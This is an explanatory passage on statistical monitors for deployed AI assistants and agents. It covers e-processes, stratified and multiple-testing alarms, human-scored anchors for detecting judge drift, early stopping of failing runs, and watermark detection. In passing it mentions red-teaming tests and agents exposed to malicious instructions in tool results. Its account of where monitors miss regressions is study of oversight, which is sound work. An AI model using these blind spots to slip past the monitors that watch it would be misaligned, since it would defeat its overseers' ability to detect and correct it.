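0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 2% = 2.36%.

A gambler who bets on the pooled stream, and knows both overall rates exactly, has a log-growth of

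0.0236 ln(0.0236/0.02) + 0.9764 ln(0.9764/0.98) ≈ 0.00031

per output. At α = 5%, the alarm takes about 9,600 outputs. By then the assistant has answered about 190 legal questions, and the judge has flagged 38 of the answers.

### Fifty monitors instead of one

The healthy 98% of the traffic dilutes the evidence. The team can avoid this by stratifying the traffic, or dividing it into groups, and running a separate e-process for each. Suppose it uses fifty groups of equal size. If every monitor had a threshold of 20, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 92%, even with independent groups. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% false-alarm limit equally among the fifty monitors. This raises each threshold to 1,000 and keeps the chance that any monitor ever raises a false alarm to at most 5%.

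In the legal group, the log-growth per output is

0.20 ln(0.20/0.02) + 0.80 ln(0.80/0.98) ≈ 0.298,

so wealth reaches 1,000 after ln(1,000)/0.298, or about 23 legal questions. These arrive within about 1,160 outputs of the whole assistant, compared with 9,600 for the pooled monitor. A team that had known where to look could have used a threshold of 20 and needed about 10 legal questions.

Stratifying is a bad choice if every group gets slightly worse. When the flag rate rises from 2% to 5% everywhere, a typical group needs 424 of its own outputs to reach the threshold of 1,000, or about 21,000 outputs overall, while the pooled monitor needs 184. The team can run both, giving half of the 5% false-alarm probability to the pooled monitor and half to the fifty groups. The thresholds are then 40 and 2,000, and the delays are about 227 outputs for the general regression and 1,270 for the legal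 one.

If certain outputs led the team to define a group, it can't also count them as evidence about that group.

Yitao Li tested the effect of dilution in *Who Drifted*, on streams of 1,200 answers about six topics. Partway through each stream, Li made the answers less helpful in creative writing only. When a strong judge scored 30% of the answers, a monitor that pooled the topics missed 58% of the severe regressions and all of the mild ones. Separate monitors for each topic missed 5% of the severe regressions and 27% of the mild ones. But when the judge scored only 10% of the answers, the separate monitors also missed nearly all of the mild regressions.

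### Why e-values can be averaged

If the team wants a single alarm for the whole service, it can average the wealth of the fifty gamblers, which amounts to splitting one dollar into fifty stakes of two cents. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, whether or not the quantities depend on each other. So if each gambler's expected wealth is at most 1, the expected value of their average wealth is also at most 1.

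The average reaches 20 when the fifty amounts add up to 1,000. A single group's amount reaching 1,000 is enough, so this alarm never comes later than the Bonferroni alarm, and it can come earlier if several groups regress together. The alarm doesn't identify which group regressed, but the team can look at which gamblers have the most money.

Multiplying the amounts is riskier. Suppose two e-values are each worth 20 with probability 1/20 and 0 otherwise, and always agree because they come from the same outputs. Their product is 400 with probability 1/20, so its expected value is 20 instead of 1. Multiplication is valid if each bet is fair given the results of the earlier ones, as it is for successive outputs of one stream. If all fifty gamblers bet on a rise to 5%, the product of their wealth is exactly the pooled gambler's wealth. When only the legal answers get worse, the losses of the other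 49 gamblers shrink the whole product, whereas with an average each of them can lose only its two-cent stake.

Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, prove that when the dependence between e-values is unknown, no valid rule that treats them all alike can combine them into a value above both 1 and their average. Suppose two monitors have e-values of 30 and 10, and a rule combines these into 25 instead of 20. The rule is invalid because two e-values could be 30 and 10, in random order, with probability 1/20, and both 0 otherwise. Each would have an expected value of 1, but the combined value would be 25 at least one time in twenty, so its expected value would be at least 1.25.

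### False alarms among many monitors

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm, but a company that runs many monitors may care more about the share of its alarms that are false. In the earlier example of 1,000 assistants, ten regressed, and five out of six alarms could be false even though every monitor met its 5% guarantee. The false discovery rate is the expected share of alarms that are false, counting the share as zero when there are no alarms.

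Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, limit this rate with a procedure called e-BH, after the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for p-values. The company ranks its K monitors by wealth and reports the top r, where r is the largest number for which the r-th highest wealth is at least

K/(αr).

With 1,000 assistants and α = 10%, the wealth threshold is 10,000 if the company reports one assistant, 5,000 if it reports two and 1,000 if it reports ten. The company can therefore report all ten regressed assistants once each reaches a wealth of 1,000. This takes about 424 outputs per assistant, compared with 184 for a threshold of 20, and the expected share of false alarms among the reported assistants is at most 10%.

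To prove this, suppose the company reports R monitors. Each has a wealth of at least K/(αR), so 1/R is at most α/K times that wealth. Each false alarm adds 1/R to the false share, which is therefore at most α/K times the total wealth of the healthy monitors. The expected value of that total is at most K, so the expected false share is at most α. The proof uses only sums of expected values, so it holds under any dependence between monitors. For p-values, arbitrary dependence can raise the false discovery rate of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure by a factor of up to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, or about 7.5 for 1,000 monitors. Dependence matters here because a company's assistants often share servers, users and a judge.

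*Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that the actual false discovery rate of e-BH is often far below the limit, so the method misses changes it could have reported without exceeding that limit.

### Checking the list continuously

A company can recompute the e-BH list at every check and act on it at any stopping time. But an assistant on today's list may drop off tomorrow's because its own wealth or another assistant's has fallen. Ranking each monitor by its highest wealth so far would keep old alarms, but this has no general guarantee of controlling the false discovery rate. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide, 2025) gives an example with two dependent e-processes in which the rate rises to about 1.08α, slightly above the limit of α. In a simulation with 200 dependent hypotheses, the rate stayed below the limit.

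Shrinking the highest wealth M, for example to √M − 1, restores the guarantee. In the example with ten regressed assistants, √M − 1 must reach 1,000, so M must reach about a million. That doubles the detection time from 424 outputs to about 850.

Each e-process also has to stay valid when the team can see all the other streams. Suppose two monitors score the same outputs, but one runs an hour behind. The faster monitor reveals which bets the slower one is about to lose. If the slower gambler has $1 on a fair double-or-nothing bet, a team that always stops before a loss ends with $1 or $2, an average of $1.50. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that e-BH keeps its guarantee if each e-process is valid given the history of every stream. The streams may still depend on each other at the same moment, as when one outage affects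 them all.

E-detectors need a different guarantee. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that any procedure with a finite average run length eventually raises an alarm even if every assistant is healthy. If the company stops at that alarm, every change it reports is false, so the false discovery rate is 100%. They instead limit the ratio of the false discovery rate to the expected monitoring time, which they call error over patience. With the e-BH thresholds applied to e-detectors, the false discovery rate is at most α times the expected number of outputs per assistant.

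To keep it below 10% over 100,000 outputs per assistant, the company sets α to one in a million. The threshold for reporting ten of 1,000 assistants is then 100 million. Reaching that threshold takes about 1,130 outputs after a regression, no matter how late the regression happens.

### Anchors for the judge

Even when a monitor finds the right group, its result doesn't show whether the answers got worse or the judge became stricter. The judge is often a commercial model that its provider can update without notice. A team that mistakes a stricter judge for worse answers may roll back a healthy release, and a team that makes the opposite mistake may leave a real regression in service.

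Li separates the two explanations with a second monitor. The main monitor tracks the assistant. A cheap judge scores every output, a stronger judge scores a random sample, and prediction-powered e-values combine their scores. Each pair of topic and scoring criterion, such as helpfulness, has its own e-process, which tests whether the average score has fallen more than 0.05 below its healthy level.

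The second monitor watches the strong judge. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside a fixed set of answers that people have already scored, called anchors. In Li's main design there are 200. After every fifth output, the software picks an anchor at random and has the current judge score it again. The gap is the judge's score minus the human score. If the judge gives 0.50 where people gave 0.75, the gap is −0.25, which the software rescales to lie between 0 and 1:

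g = (gap + 1)/2 = 0.375.

For each criterion, one gambler bets that g will rise above g₀, the original judge's average over all the anchors, and another bets that g will fall below g₀. Five criteria give ten e-processes, so a Bonferroni threshold of 100 for each limits the chance of a false alarm about the judge to 10%.

The anchor answers and their human scores are fixed, so only a change in the judge can change the gap between its scores and the human ones. If the assistant regresses but the judge doesn't change, the chance of wrongly blaming the judge is therefore at most 10%.

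This argument treats g₀ as exact. It was exact in Li's experiments, which reused stored scores, but many live judges score the same answer slightly differently on different calls. The baseline would then be an estimate, with the same risk of a steady unfair advantage as any small calibration set. The human scores must also stay correct. If the company decides that answers should be shorter and updates its judge accordingly, the old scores no longer reflect what it wants, and people have to score the anchors again.

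### Why the anchors must be fast

A change in the judge affects both monitors, because the same judge scores the anchors and the live outputs. A stricter judge can therefore make the main monitor raise an alarm about a healthy product. Li's rule compares the two alarm times using a guard window of W outputs:

- If neither monitor raises an alarm, there is no verdict.
- If the anchor monitor raises its alarm first, or no more than W outputs after the main monitor, the verdict is "judge".
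- If the main monitor raises an alarm and the anchor monitor doesn't do so within W more outputs, the verdict is "system".

For the verdict to be right, the anchor monitor must raise its alarm no more than W outputs after the main monitor, where W is the length of the guard window. Suppose both monitors need 184 observations to detect a stricter judge. If the main monitor gets one from every output and the anchor monitor gets one from every twentieth, the main monitor raises its alarm after 184 outputs and the anchor monitor after 3,680. The guard window must then be at least about 3,500 outputs. With an anchor after every fifth output, a window of about 740 is enough.

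Widening the window only makes the team wait longer before it can blame the product. It doesn't raise the 10% limit on wrongly blaming the judge, because that limit covers the whole time the anchor monitor runs.

### Two real changes of judge

Li tested the design on two datasets, one of assistant answers (HelpSteer2) and one of summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR), with 1,498 items each. The strong judge was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each condition had 60 streams of 1,200 outputs, and any change came after output 300. The streams replayed stored scores. Li simulated each product regression by drawing the later answers on one topic from those the strong judge had scored low and the cheap judge had scored high.

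The changes of judge were more realistic. In one, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced the original judge and raised most average scores slightly, by at most 0.07. The anchor monitor detected this in all 60 streams of assistant answers, after a median of about 500 outputs, and in 50 of the 60 streams of summaries, after a median of about 555. With only 50 anchors and one check every twenty outputs, it detected the change in 4 of 60 streams on each dataset.

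The rule never attributed this change to the product, but the main monitor tests only for falling scores, so a more lenient judge couldn't have triggered it. A more lenient judge can also keep the monitor from detecting a real regression.

The other change was a stricter prompt, which told the same judge to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. It lowered the average scores by up to 0.15 for assistant answers and 0.23 for summaries. This table shows how often the verdict was "system". Half of the 120 streams had only the change of judge, and the other half also had a product regression.

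| Guard window | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 outputs | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 outputs | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 outputs | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

Li counts all of these as errors, which is a little harsh because seven of the ten in the last row come from streams where the product had regressed. But Li also counts a "judge" verdict as correct for those streams, even though it leaves the regression unreported. A team that gets a "judge" verdict should repair or replace the judge and then test the product again.

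The rule did better on the summaries because the stricter prompt changed their scores more, so the anchor monitor took a median of 205 outputs to detect the change instead of 370. In a separate test with a large artificial shift, sparse anchors and a window of 50 outputs, only the judge had changed, but the rule wrongly blamed the product in 48 of 60 streams of assistant answers and 58 of 60 streams of summaries.

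When only the product regressed, the verdict was "system" in 41 of 60 streams of assistant answers and 56 of 60 streams of summaries. Most of the other streams had no alarm. For some combinations of topic and criterion, such as the complexity of answers about mathematics, the main monitor detected no regressions.

Monitoring cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every output. The cheap judge accounted for about 12 percentage points of this, the sampled outputs for 30 and the anchors for 20. Sampling 2% of outputs until evidence builds up and checking an anchor every twenty outputs lowers the cost to 21%, but this version misses most product regressions.

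### Comparison with ordinary tests

Li also ran two other detectors on the anchor scores. One was a z-test on a rolling window, repeated after every anchor at the 5% level. The other was Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, with a threshold set to give false alarms in 10% of 60 extra healthy streams. Each cell shows the result for assistant answers first and summaries second.

| | Rolling z-test | Page–Hinkley | Anchor e-process |
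|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, nothing changed | 75%, 67% | 8%, 3% | 3%, 3% |
| New judge model detected | 73%, 83% | 8%, 40% | 97%, 83% |
| Stricter prompt detected | 73%, 83% | 65%, 100% | 97%, 100% |

The z-test was the fastest detector, but in 16 of the 60 streams of assistant answers it raised its alarm before anything had changed. The e-process detected the new judge model in only 58 of the 60 streams (97%), probably because two of the 60 alarms mentioned earlier also came before the change.

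These results are good evidence against repeating a z-test, but weaker evidence that the e-process would beat Page–Hinkley in a long deployment, because the judge always changed early, after about 60 anchor checks. The e-process sets its bets from the average of all past gaps, so after months of healthy scores it would respond slowly to a new gap. An e-detector on the anchors would avoid this delay.

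### Changes that an average gap can hide

The anchor monitor tests only the average gap for each criterion across all topics, so it would take longer to detect a judge that becomes stricter only about code. A fault in legal answers takes longer to detect for the same reason.

A judge can also change without its average score moving much. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared successive versions of three open models as judges of research proposals. Gemma 4 scored the weakest third of proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did and the strongest third 0.43 higher, but its overall average was only 0.11 lower. The difference on the anchors was 0.30, which overstated the overall shift. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the anchors understated the shift, at 0.45 instead of 0.73.

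Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote specific comments about each one. Its average score also moved, so an anchor monitor might have raised an alarm, but correcting the average would not have made the scores useful again.

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls before a team adopts a new judge. If more than half of the scores have the same value, or the judge barely separates good anchors from bad ones, the team shouldn't use it. If the ranking has changed by more than the judge's normal variation, the team should score the old outputs again or keep the old judge. If only the average has moved, the team can recalibrate the scores. Zhang and Yang chose the cutoffs after seeing some of their data, then applied them unchanged to two further pairs of commercial models.

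The audit works only if the team knows the judge is about to change. To catch a silent collapse like Mistral's, the team could add an e-process that bets on how often the judge gives its most common score. If that share rose from 40% of anchors to 93%, the best bet would detect the change after about five anchors at α = 5%.

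## Can the same method watch a single answer as it is written?

Even when nothing has changed, 2% of the assistant's answers in the running example are faulty, and a drift monitor should ignore them. But a team may also want to stop a faulty answer before the user reads all of it, or stop an agent once its attempt is clearly failing. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, such as searches and calculations.

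The test now runs over the steps of one output, and the null hypothesis is that this output is acceptable. A new test starts with each output, so α limits the share of good outputs that ever trigger an alarm. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks a day and fails at 2% of them. With α at 5%, the monitor may raise up to 49 false alarms a day among the 980 successful runs, more than twice the 20 failures.

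Checking a single output repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per check becomes 40% over ten independent checks. The team running the monitor also has to decide what counts as one output. If an agent may retry a task ten times and people review whole tasks, the false-alarm limit has to apply to the task, not to each attempt.

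### From step scores to wealth

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies an e-process to single runs. The method works with any verifier, meaning a model that scores a run after each step. The score usually estimates the chance that the run will succeed, so high scores are good here.

Successful and failed runs tend to produce different sequences of scores. Wealth after t steps is the likelihood ratio

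W_t = (probability density of the scores so far in failed runs) / (their density in successful runs).

The ratio covers the whole sequence at once, so the scores within a run can depend on each other in any way. If the team knew both densities, W would be a test martingale for the null hypothesis that the run will succeed, and the usual threshold of 1/α would apply.

In practice the team has to estimate the ratio. By Bayes' rule, it equals

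(chance of failure given the scores / chance of success given the scores) × (overall success rate / overall failure rate).

The team collects a few hundred finished runs, labels each a success or failure, and trains a separate classifier for each step to predict failure from the scores up to that point. Here is an invented run by an agent that succeeds at 60% of its tasks.

| Steps seen | Estimated chance of failure | Wealth |
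|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 55% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 80% | 6.0 |
| 3 | 94% | 23.5 |

At α = 5%, the alarm comes at step 3. Wealth reaches 20 when the estimated chance of failure reaches 93% for this agent, or 69% for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time.

Stopping every run whose estimated chance of success falls below 5% wouldn't limit the false-alarm rate, even if the estimates were perfectly accurate. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example, worked out here for 100,000 runs. The verifier gives 99,000 runs a 0.5% chance of success, and 495 of them would succeed. It gives the other 1,000 a 50% chance, and 500 would succeed. Even a 1% cutoff would stop 495 of the 995 successful runs, a false-alarm rate of about 50%.

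### A threshold from finished runs

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) call the version with the threshold 1/α e-valuator-anytime. Its guarantee holds only if the estimated ratios are correct. If the classifiers overstate the chance of failure, wealth can grow during a good run. The separate classifiers also may not agree with each other, so the estimated wealth may not be a fair game from one step to the next.

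The calibrated version allows for these errors. The team sets aside some of the labeled runs, keeps the successful ones, and records the highest wealth that each reached. It then picks one of these peaks as the cutoff, and an alarm requires wealth above it. With 100 successful runs and α at 10%, the cutoff is the fifth-highest peak. The tenth-highest would be too optimistic, because the sample may contain unusually high or low peaks. With the fifth-highest, the true false-alarm rate is at most 10% for at least 95% of calibration sets.

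This cutoff is valid however often the team checks, because a run triggers an alarm at some step if and only if its highest wealth exceeds the cutoff. Each run contributes one number, its highest wealth, and the calibration runs went through the same checks as the new one. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) applies the same argument to image generators, which build a picture over many steps. If past and new runs are exchangeable, a cutoff based on the maximum over each whole run limits the chance that a new run ever raises a false alarm.

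A drift monitor can't use this shortcut because the team would need the highest wealth from many healthy deployments, each followed from launch to retirement. For a 5% limit with 95% confidence, it would need at least 59 of them, because the chance that 59 peaks all fall below the correct cutoff is 0.95^59, just under 5%. It is much easier to collect 59 successful agent runs than 59 complete deployments that are all comparable to the current one. An open-ended stream also has no final peak to record, whereas Ville's inequality doesn't require a collection of past peaks.

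### What the e-valuator caught

Sadhuka and colleagues tested both versions on mathematics problems, general and medical questions, and chess games. They used 20% of each dataset for calibration and the rest for testing. These are their results at a very permissive α of 50% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches.

| Method | Successful runs stopped | Failed runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
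| Recalibrated verifier score, stopped below 50% | 61% | 84% |
| E-valuator, calibrated cutoff | 48% | 81% |
| E-valuator, threshold 1/α | 21% | 62% |

The recalibrated score exceeded the limit and the e-valuator did not. But a monitor that stops almost half of the successful runs has little practical use. The main cause is the verifier, which on HotpotQA scored a successful run above a failed one only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

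The threshold 1/α is very conservative for short runs because it also guards against false alarms at steps the run never reaches. The medical runs averaged 2.4 steps, and at α = 50% only 4.5% of the successful ones triggered an alarm. In chess, where games often last more than 50 moves, the false alarm rate exceeded the limit when α was low, which Sadhuka and colleagues attribute to errors in the estimated ratios. They also tried the random threshold of Ramdas and Manole, which suits runs with a definite end, but with estimated ratios the false alarm rate exceeded the limit on two datasets.

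Stopping bad runs early can save computation. On mathematics problems, the e-valuator cut tokens by 19%, while the share of problems solved fell from 58% to 50%. Skipping 19% of the problems at random would have left about 47% solved, so the e-valuator's advantage over random skipping was only about three percentage points. Stopping runs based on the verifier's own scores did worse than random skipping, because it ended failing runs so late that keeping the same accuracy took more than 95% of the tokens.

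### One threshold on the raw score

The proof behind the calibrated cutoff works for any number computed from the scores, so the density ratio isn't needed for validity. Schirmer and colleagues test the simplest alternative, which raises an alarm the first time the verifier's score falls below a fixed threshold λ. They set λ in two ways.

Conformal risk control chooses the highest λ for which

(false alarms in calibration + 1) / (number of good calibration outputs + 1) ≤ α.

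With 99 good outputs and α = 5%, λ may trigger at most four false alarms among them. If we add a new good output, its lowest score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it is one of the five lowest with probability 5%. This limit holds on average over calibration sets, but for about 44% of sets of this size, the true false-alarm rate is above 5%.

The second method computes an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate and chooses the highest λ for which the bound is at most α. This gives the same kind of guarantee as the calibrated e-valuator. With 99 good outputs and 95% confidence, it allows at most one false alarm in calibration, so the threshold is lower and the monitor misses more failures.

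Schirmer and colleagues compared these thresholds with both e-valuators, using the same scores as input to every monitor. In the mathematics test, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral 7B solved 26%. In the red-teaming test, people tried to make a model misbehave over several turns. A third dataset, FineHarm, contained single harmful and harmless answers, which a specially trained verifier scored token by token.

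| Test | False alarms | Most failures found | Earliest alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | E-valuator with threshold 1/α exceeded its 5% and 10% targets on Mistral | E-valuator with threshold 1/α, at low targets | Single threshold |
| Red-teaming | All within target | Calibrated e-valuator | Single threshold |
| FineHarm | All within target | Single threshold | Single threshold |

On Mistral, the e-valuator with the 1/α threshold found more failures at those targets partly because it exceeded its false-alarm limit. It may have had too few successful runs to learn from, since Mistral failed three out of four problems. In mathematics, the calibrated e-valuator and the confidence-bound threshold found about the same number of failures.

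In mathematics, the single thresholds raised their correct alarms about halfway through the answer, and the e-valuators raised theirs much later. This result is harder to interpret because Schirmer and colleagues averaged the delay only over the failures that each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches late, difficult failures looks slower. Sadhuka and colleagues found the reverse when they gave the raw score a calibrated cutoff too. On HotpotQA at α = 40%, their method stopped failing runs after 3.2 steps on average, against 4.3 for the raw score.

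A single threshold ignores any pattern in when scores fall. If good answers often get a low score at the first step, λ has to be below that score, and the monitor then misses similar scores later, when they would be a bad sign. The e-valuator's separate classifiers can learn this pattern. But unlike the e-valuator, the single threshold lets a team set λ to limit the share of failures it misses, though this causes more false alarms.

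The choice of verifier mattered more than the choice of monitor. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the mathematics verifier with Mistral's own token probabilities, the share of failures caught fell from over 90% to about 50% at a false-alarm target of 30%. The single threshold therefore seems the sensible place to start for a team with labeled outputs, and the e-valuator seems worth adding if it catches clearly more failures on held-out runs.

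All of these calibrated thresholds rely on new outputs resembling the calibration outputs. Gao tested monitors on agents that read malicious instructions hidden in tool results. Thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% produced false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases.

Some methods avoid calibration by testing a different null hypothesis. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) tests the hypothesis that a signal of progress in the model's reasoning has no upward trend. Rejecting that hypothesis doesn't show that the answer is right. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Valid Stopping for LLM Generation via Empirical Dynamic Formal Lift*, use an e-process to decide when an answer contains enough information for generation to stop. Even with an additional correctness check, 10.9% of the stopped answers were wrong.

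### Watermarks and machine-written text

Watermark detection suits e-processes unusually well because the null distribution is known exactly. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (Su, Wang and Zhao, 2026) studies a scheme by Scott Aaronson that OpenAI has implemented internally. Before each token, the scheme uses a secret key to generate a random-looking number between 0 and 1 for every word in the vocabulary. The model favors words with high numbers while still giving each word its intended probability.

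A detector with the key looks up the number Y of each word in the text. Without a watermark, Y is uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the word. In watermarked text, Y tends to be higher. For example, if the model is choosing between two equally likely words, it takes the one with the higher number. The best bet then multiplies wealth by 2Y. This factor has an expected value of 1 if there is no watermark. If there is one, log-wealth grows by ln 2 − 1/2, or 0.19, per word on average, so detection at α = 5% takes about 16 such words. When the model is certain of the next word, the watermark has no effect, so the word provides no evidence.

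When Su and colleagues repeated ordinary watermark tests as the text grew, the tests' false-alarm rates rose quickly, while those of the e-processes stayed within their limit. Some ordinary tests were better at finding watermarks in a text of fixed length, though the recommended e-process was roughly comparable.

Without a watermark, a detector needs human writing for comparison. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, monitor a source that publishes one text after another, such as a social media account. They compare each new text's detector score with that of a random text from a pool of human writing, and bet that the average scores differ. They do this because running an ordinary detector on every text would eventually flag almost any human author.

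An alarm shows only that the source differs from the pool. A human author with an unusual style could also trigger one, so Chen and Wang offer a version that tolerates a small difference between the averages. The team must base that tolerance on what it knows about how much human authors vary.

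## Do the guarantees hold on real deployment streams?

Every monitor that multiplies one factor per output relies on Ville's inequality, which requires the next factor to have an expected value of at most 1 while nothing is wrong, whatever has happened so far. In the running example, this means the chance that the next output is flagged must stay at or below 2%, regardless of what came before.

This premise cannot be replaced by a weaker one if the source of the data can react to what has already happened. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) shows that an e-process then stays valid only if it is a product of factors that are each fair given the past.

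A healthy assistant can therefore have an overall flag rate of exactly 2% and still violate the premise, because faults tend to come in groups.

### Ten outputs, one fault

Suppose every conversation has ten outputs, and the judge flags either all of them or none, perhaps because the assistant misread a file at the start. If the judge flags 2% of conversations, the flag rate across outputs is also 2%. The bet on the first output of each conversation is fair. But once the judge has flagged that output, it is certain to flag the next nine, and each of those flags multiplies the gambler's wealth by 2.5.

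A faulty conversation multiplies her wealth by 2.5^10, or about 9,500, and a clean one multiplies it by 0.969^10, or 0.733. The expected factor for one conversation is

0.02 × 9,537 + 0.98 × 0.733 ≈ 191

instead of 1. One faulty conversation among the first 20 is enough for an alarm, and a healthy assistant has a one in three chance of producing one. Over the monitor's whole life, the false-alarm probability is about one half instead of 5%.

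The team can fix this by betting once per conversation on the average score x̄ of its ten outputs, using the factor 1 + λ(x̄ − 0.02). This factor has an expected value of 1 no matter how the ten outputs depend on each other. Using it is the same as averaging the ten separate factors instead of multiplying them, just as the team could average the wealth of its fifty groups.

With shared flags, detecting the regression takes about 184 conversations, or 1,840 outputs. A better bet can't shorten this, because ten copies of one verdict carry no more information than one. If the outputs within a conversation are independent, averaging their flags delays detection very little. The best λ is then about 14 instead of 1.53, and detection takes about 196 outputs. But if the flags are shared, a gambler using λ = 14 loses wealth even after the regression. A team that doesn't know how closely the outputs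 are linked should split the dollar among several values of λ.

The bet also has to wait for the conversation to end. Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes*, treats all the data from one user or patient as a cluster and updates the evidence only when a cluster is complete. In a live service, if users abandon faulty conversations quickly, those conversations will be overrepresented among the first to finish after launch. The team can avoid this by closing every conversation a fixed time after it starts and betting in order of start time.

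Clustering also makes the calibration set less reliable. Suppose 1,000 calibration outputs come from 100 conversations, and the outputs in each conversation are either all flagged or all unflagged. About 13% of such sets contain no flags, and a team using one of them would greatly underestimate the healthy rate.

### How closely related are a model's answers?

Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, measured this kind of clustering on a language model. They study e-processes in which a model is asked the same question repeatedly until there is strong evidence that one answer comes up more than half the time. An e-process based on answers to a single prompt is a valid test of a claim about that prompt, but not of the model's average behavior over all prompts, no matter how many answers it uses.

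If ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same prompt, then for estimating the overall average, n answers are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This never exceeds 1/ρ. For Claude Haiku 4.5, ρ was 0.44 on grade-school mathematics problems and 0.48 on competition problems, so even unlimited answers to one prompt are worth only about two independent ones.

On the competition problems, the leading answer came up less than half the time on average, yet the single-prompt test reached its threshold on 24% of the prompts. Many of these results may have been correct for their own prompts, but any one of them would have been misleading as evidence about the model in general. An e-process that used one average score per prompt did not reach the threshold.

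The same calculation shows how best to use a labeling budget. If only the number of labels matters, the team should label one output per conversation. If reading the background of a conversation takes ten times as long as judging one output, the best number at ρ = 0.44 is about four outputs per conversation. These correlations describe agreement among mathematical answers, so a team would have to measure ρ for its own fault scores.

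Conversations can also depend on each other. A news event may lead thousands of users to ask the same hard question in one afternoon, and the bets are then unfair even when the test places only one per conversation. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe leave arbitrary dependence over time as an open problem.

### Daily cycles, selective sampling and feedback

Suppose a healthy assistant has a flag rate of 1% at night and 3% during the day, when people ask harder questions. The average is 2%, but each daytime output multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.015 on average. After 500 daytime outputs, her expected wealth is about $2,000. Her wealth falls again at night, but that doesn't cancel an alarm that has already occurred. If monitoring starts in the morning, the chance of a false alarm on the first day is more than one in four.

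The team can use a separate healthy rate for each hour, which restores the premise if those rates are correct. Or it can test against the highest normal rate, 3%. This requires knowing only one rate, but it raises the time to detect a 5% flag rate from 184 outputs to about 520.

Selective sampling can produce the same error without any change over time. Suppose coding questions make up 20% of traffic and have a healthy flag rate of 6%, while everything else has a rate of 1%. The overall rate is 2%. If reviewers take equal numbers of coding and non-coding outputs, they see a rate of 3.5%, and the monitor will eventually raise an alarm about a healthy assistant. The team knows its sampling rates, so it can correct for them by multiplying each coding score by 0.4 and each non-coding score by 1.6, which brings the expected score back to 2%.

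Feedback is harder to correct. Pirracchio and Xia (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, consider a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions. If doctors give extra care to patients marked as high risk, and the care works, correct warnings look like mistakes. An assistant's monitor can have a similar effect. If an alarm sends difficult questions to human staff, those questions leave the stream and the flag rate falls, even though the assistant hasn't improved. A bet on the expected score can still be fair, but the score no longer measures the assistant alone. Xie adds that after an alarm signals a new regime, a team may have to suspend its old calibration and rebuild it.

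### Alarms on every clean forecasting stream

Two studies from 2026 tested a betting monitor on real data with dependence and feedback. The first, *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026), used three pretrained models to forecast the next 96 values in five public data streams, including weather, electricity use and road traffic. A Kalman filter updated its estimates after every observation to correct the forecasts. A conformal test martingale monitored the filter's errors, and each alarm made the filter adapt faster.

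The second study, *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), looked for the causes. The table combines the main results of both studies, with α set at 5%.

| What the monitor watched | Runs with an alarm |
|---|---|
| Exchangeable synthetic scores | at most 1 of 60 |
| Real streams with no added corruption | 135 of 135 |
| Full system on synthetic data without drift | 60 of 60 |
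| The same system with its noise estimate fixed | 1 of 60 |
| Ideal scorer, fresh labels for every forecast | 2 or 3 of 60 |
| Ideal scorer, overlapping labels | 58 or 59 of 60 |
| Real forecasting errors, no filter | 45 of 45 |

If the real streams had been exchangeable, Ville's inequality would have allowed alarms in about 7 of 135 runs. Individual runs had between 18 and 1,340 alarms. The monitor differed from the textbook version, for example by ranking each error only among the last 250. But when Han and colleagues replayed the saved errors through the textbook version, it raised an alarm in all 180 runs.

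These results are consistent with Ville's inequality. "Clean" means only that the researchers had not corrupted the labels. Weather and traffic still change over time, so rejecting exchangeability was correct. But an alarm that goes off on every ordinary stream doesn't help in deciding whether the forecasts need protection.

### Where the false evidence came from

On the synthetic data without drift, the alarms came from the filter's estimate of the noise level, which was still settling when monitoring began. This made the standardized errors rise slowly, from about 90 to 96, so each new error tended to rank high among the earlier ones, which looked like drift. Extending the warm-up from 500 steps to 2,000 or 5,000 removed the alarms in all 60 runs. On the real streams, fixing the noise estimate made no difference, and all 45 runs under each feedback schedule still had alarms.

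Overlapping labels were a second cause. A forecast made now covers the next 96 values, and the forecast made one step later covers 95 of them, so a single surprising value can raise 96 consecutive scores. Han and colleagues prove that such scores are not exchangeable even if the scorer is perfect. In an exchangeable stream, every pair of scores would have the same joint distribution, but here neighboring scores share data and are dependent, while scores 96 steps apart share none and are independent.

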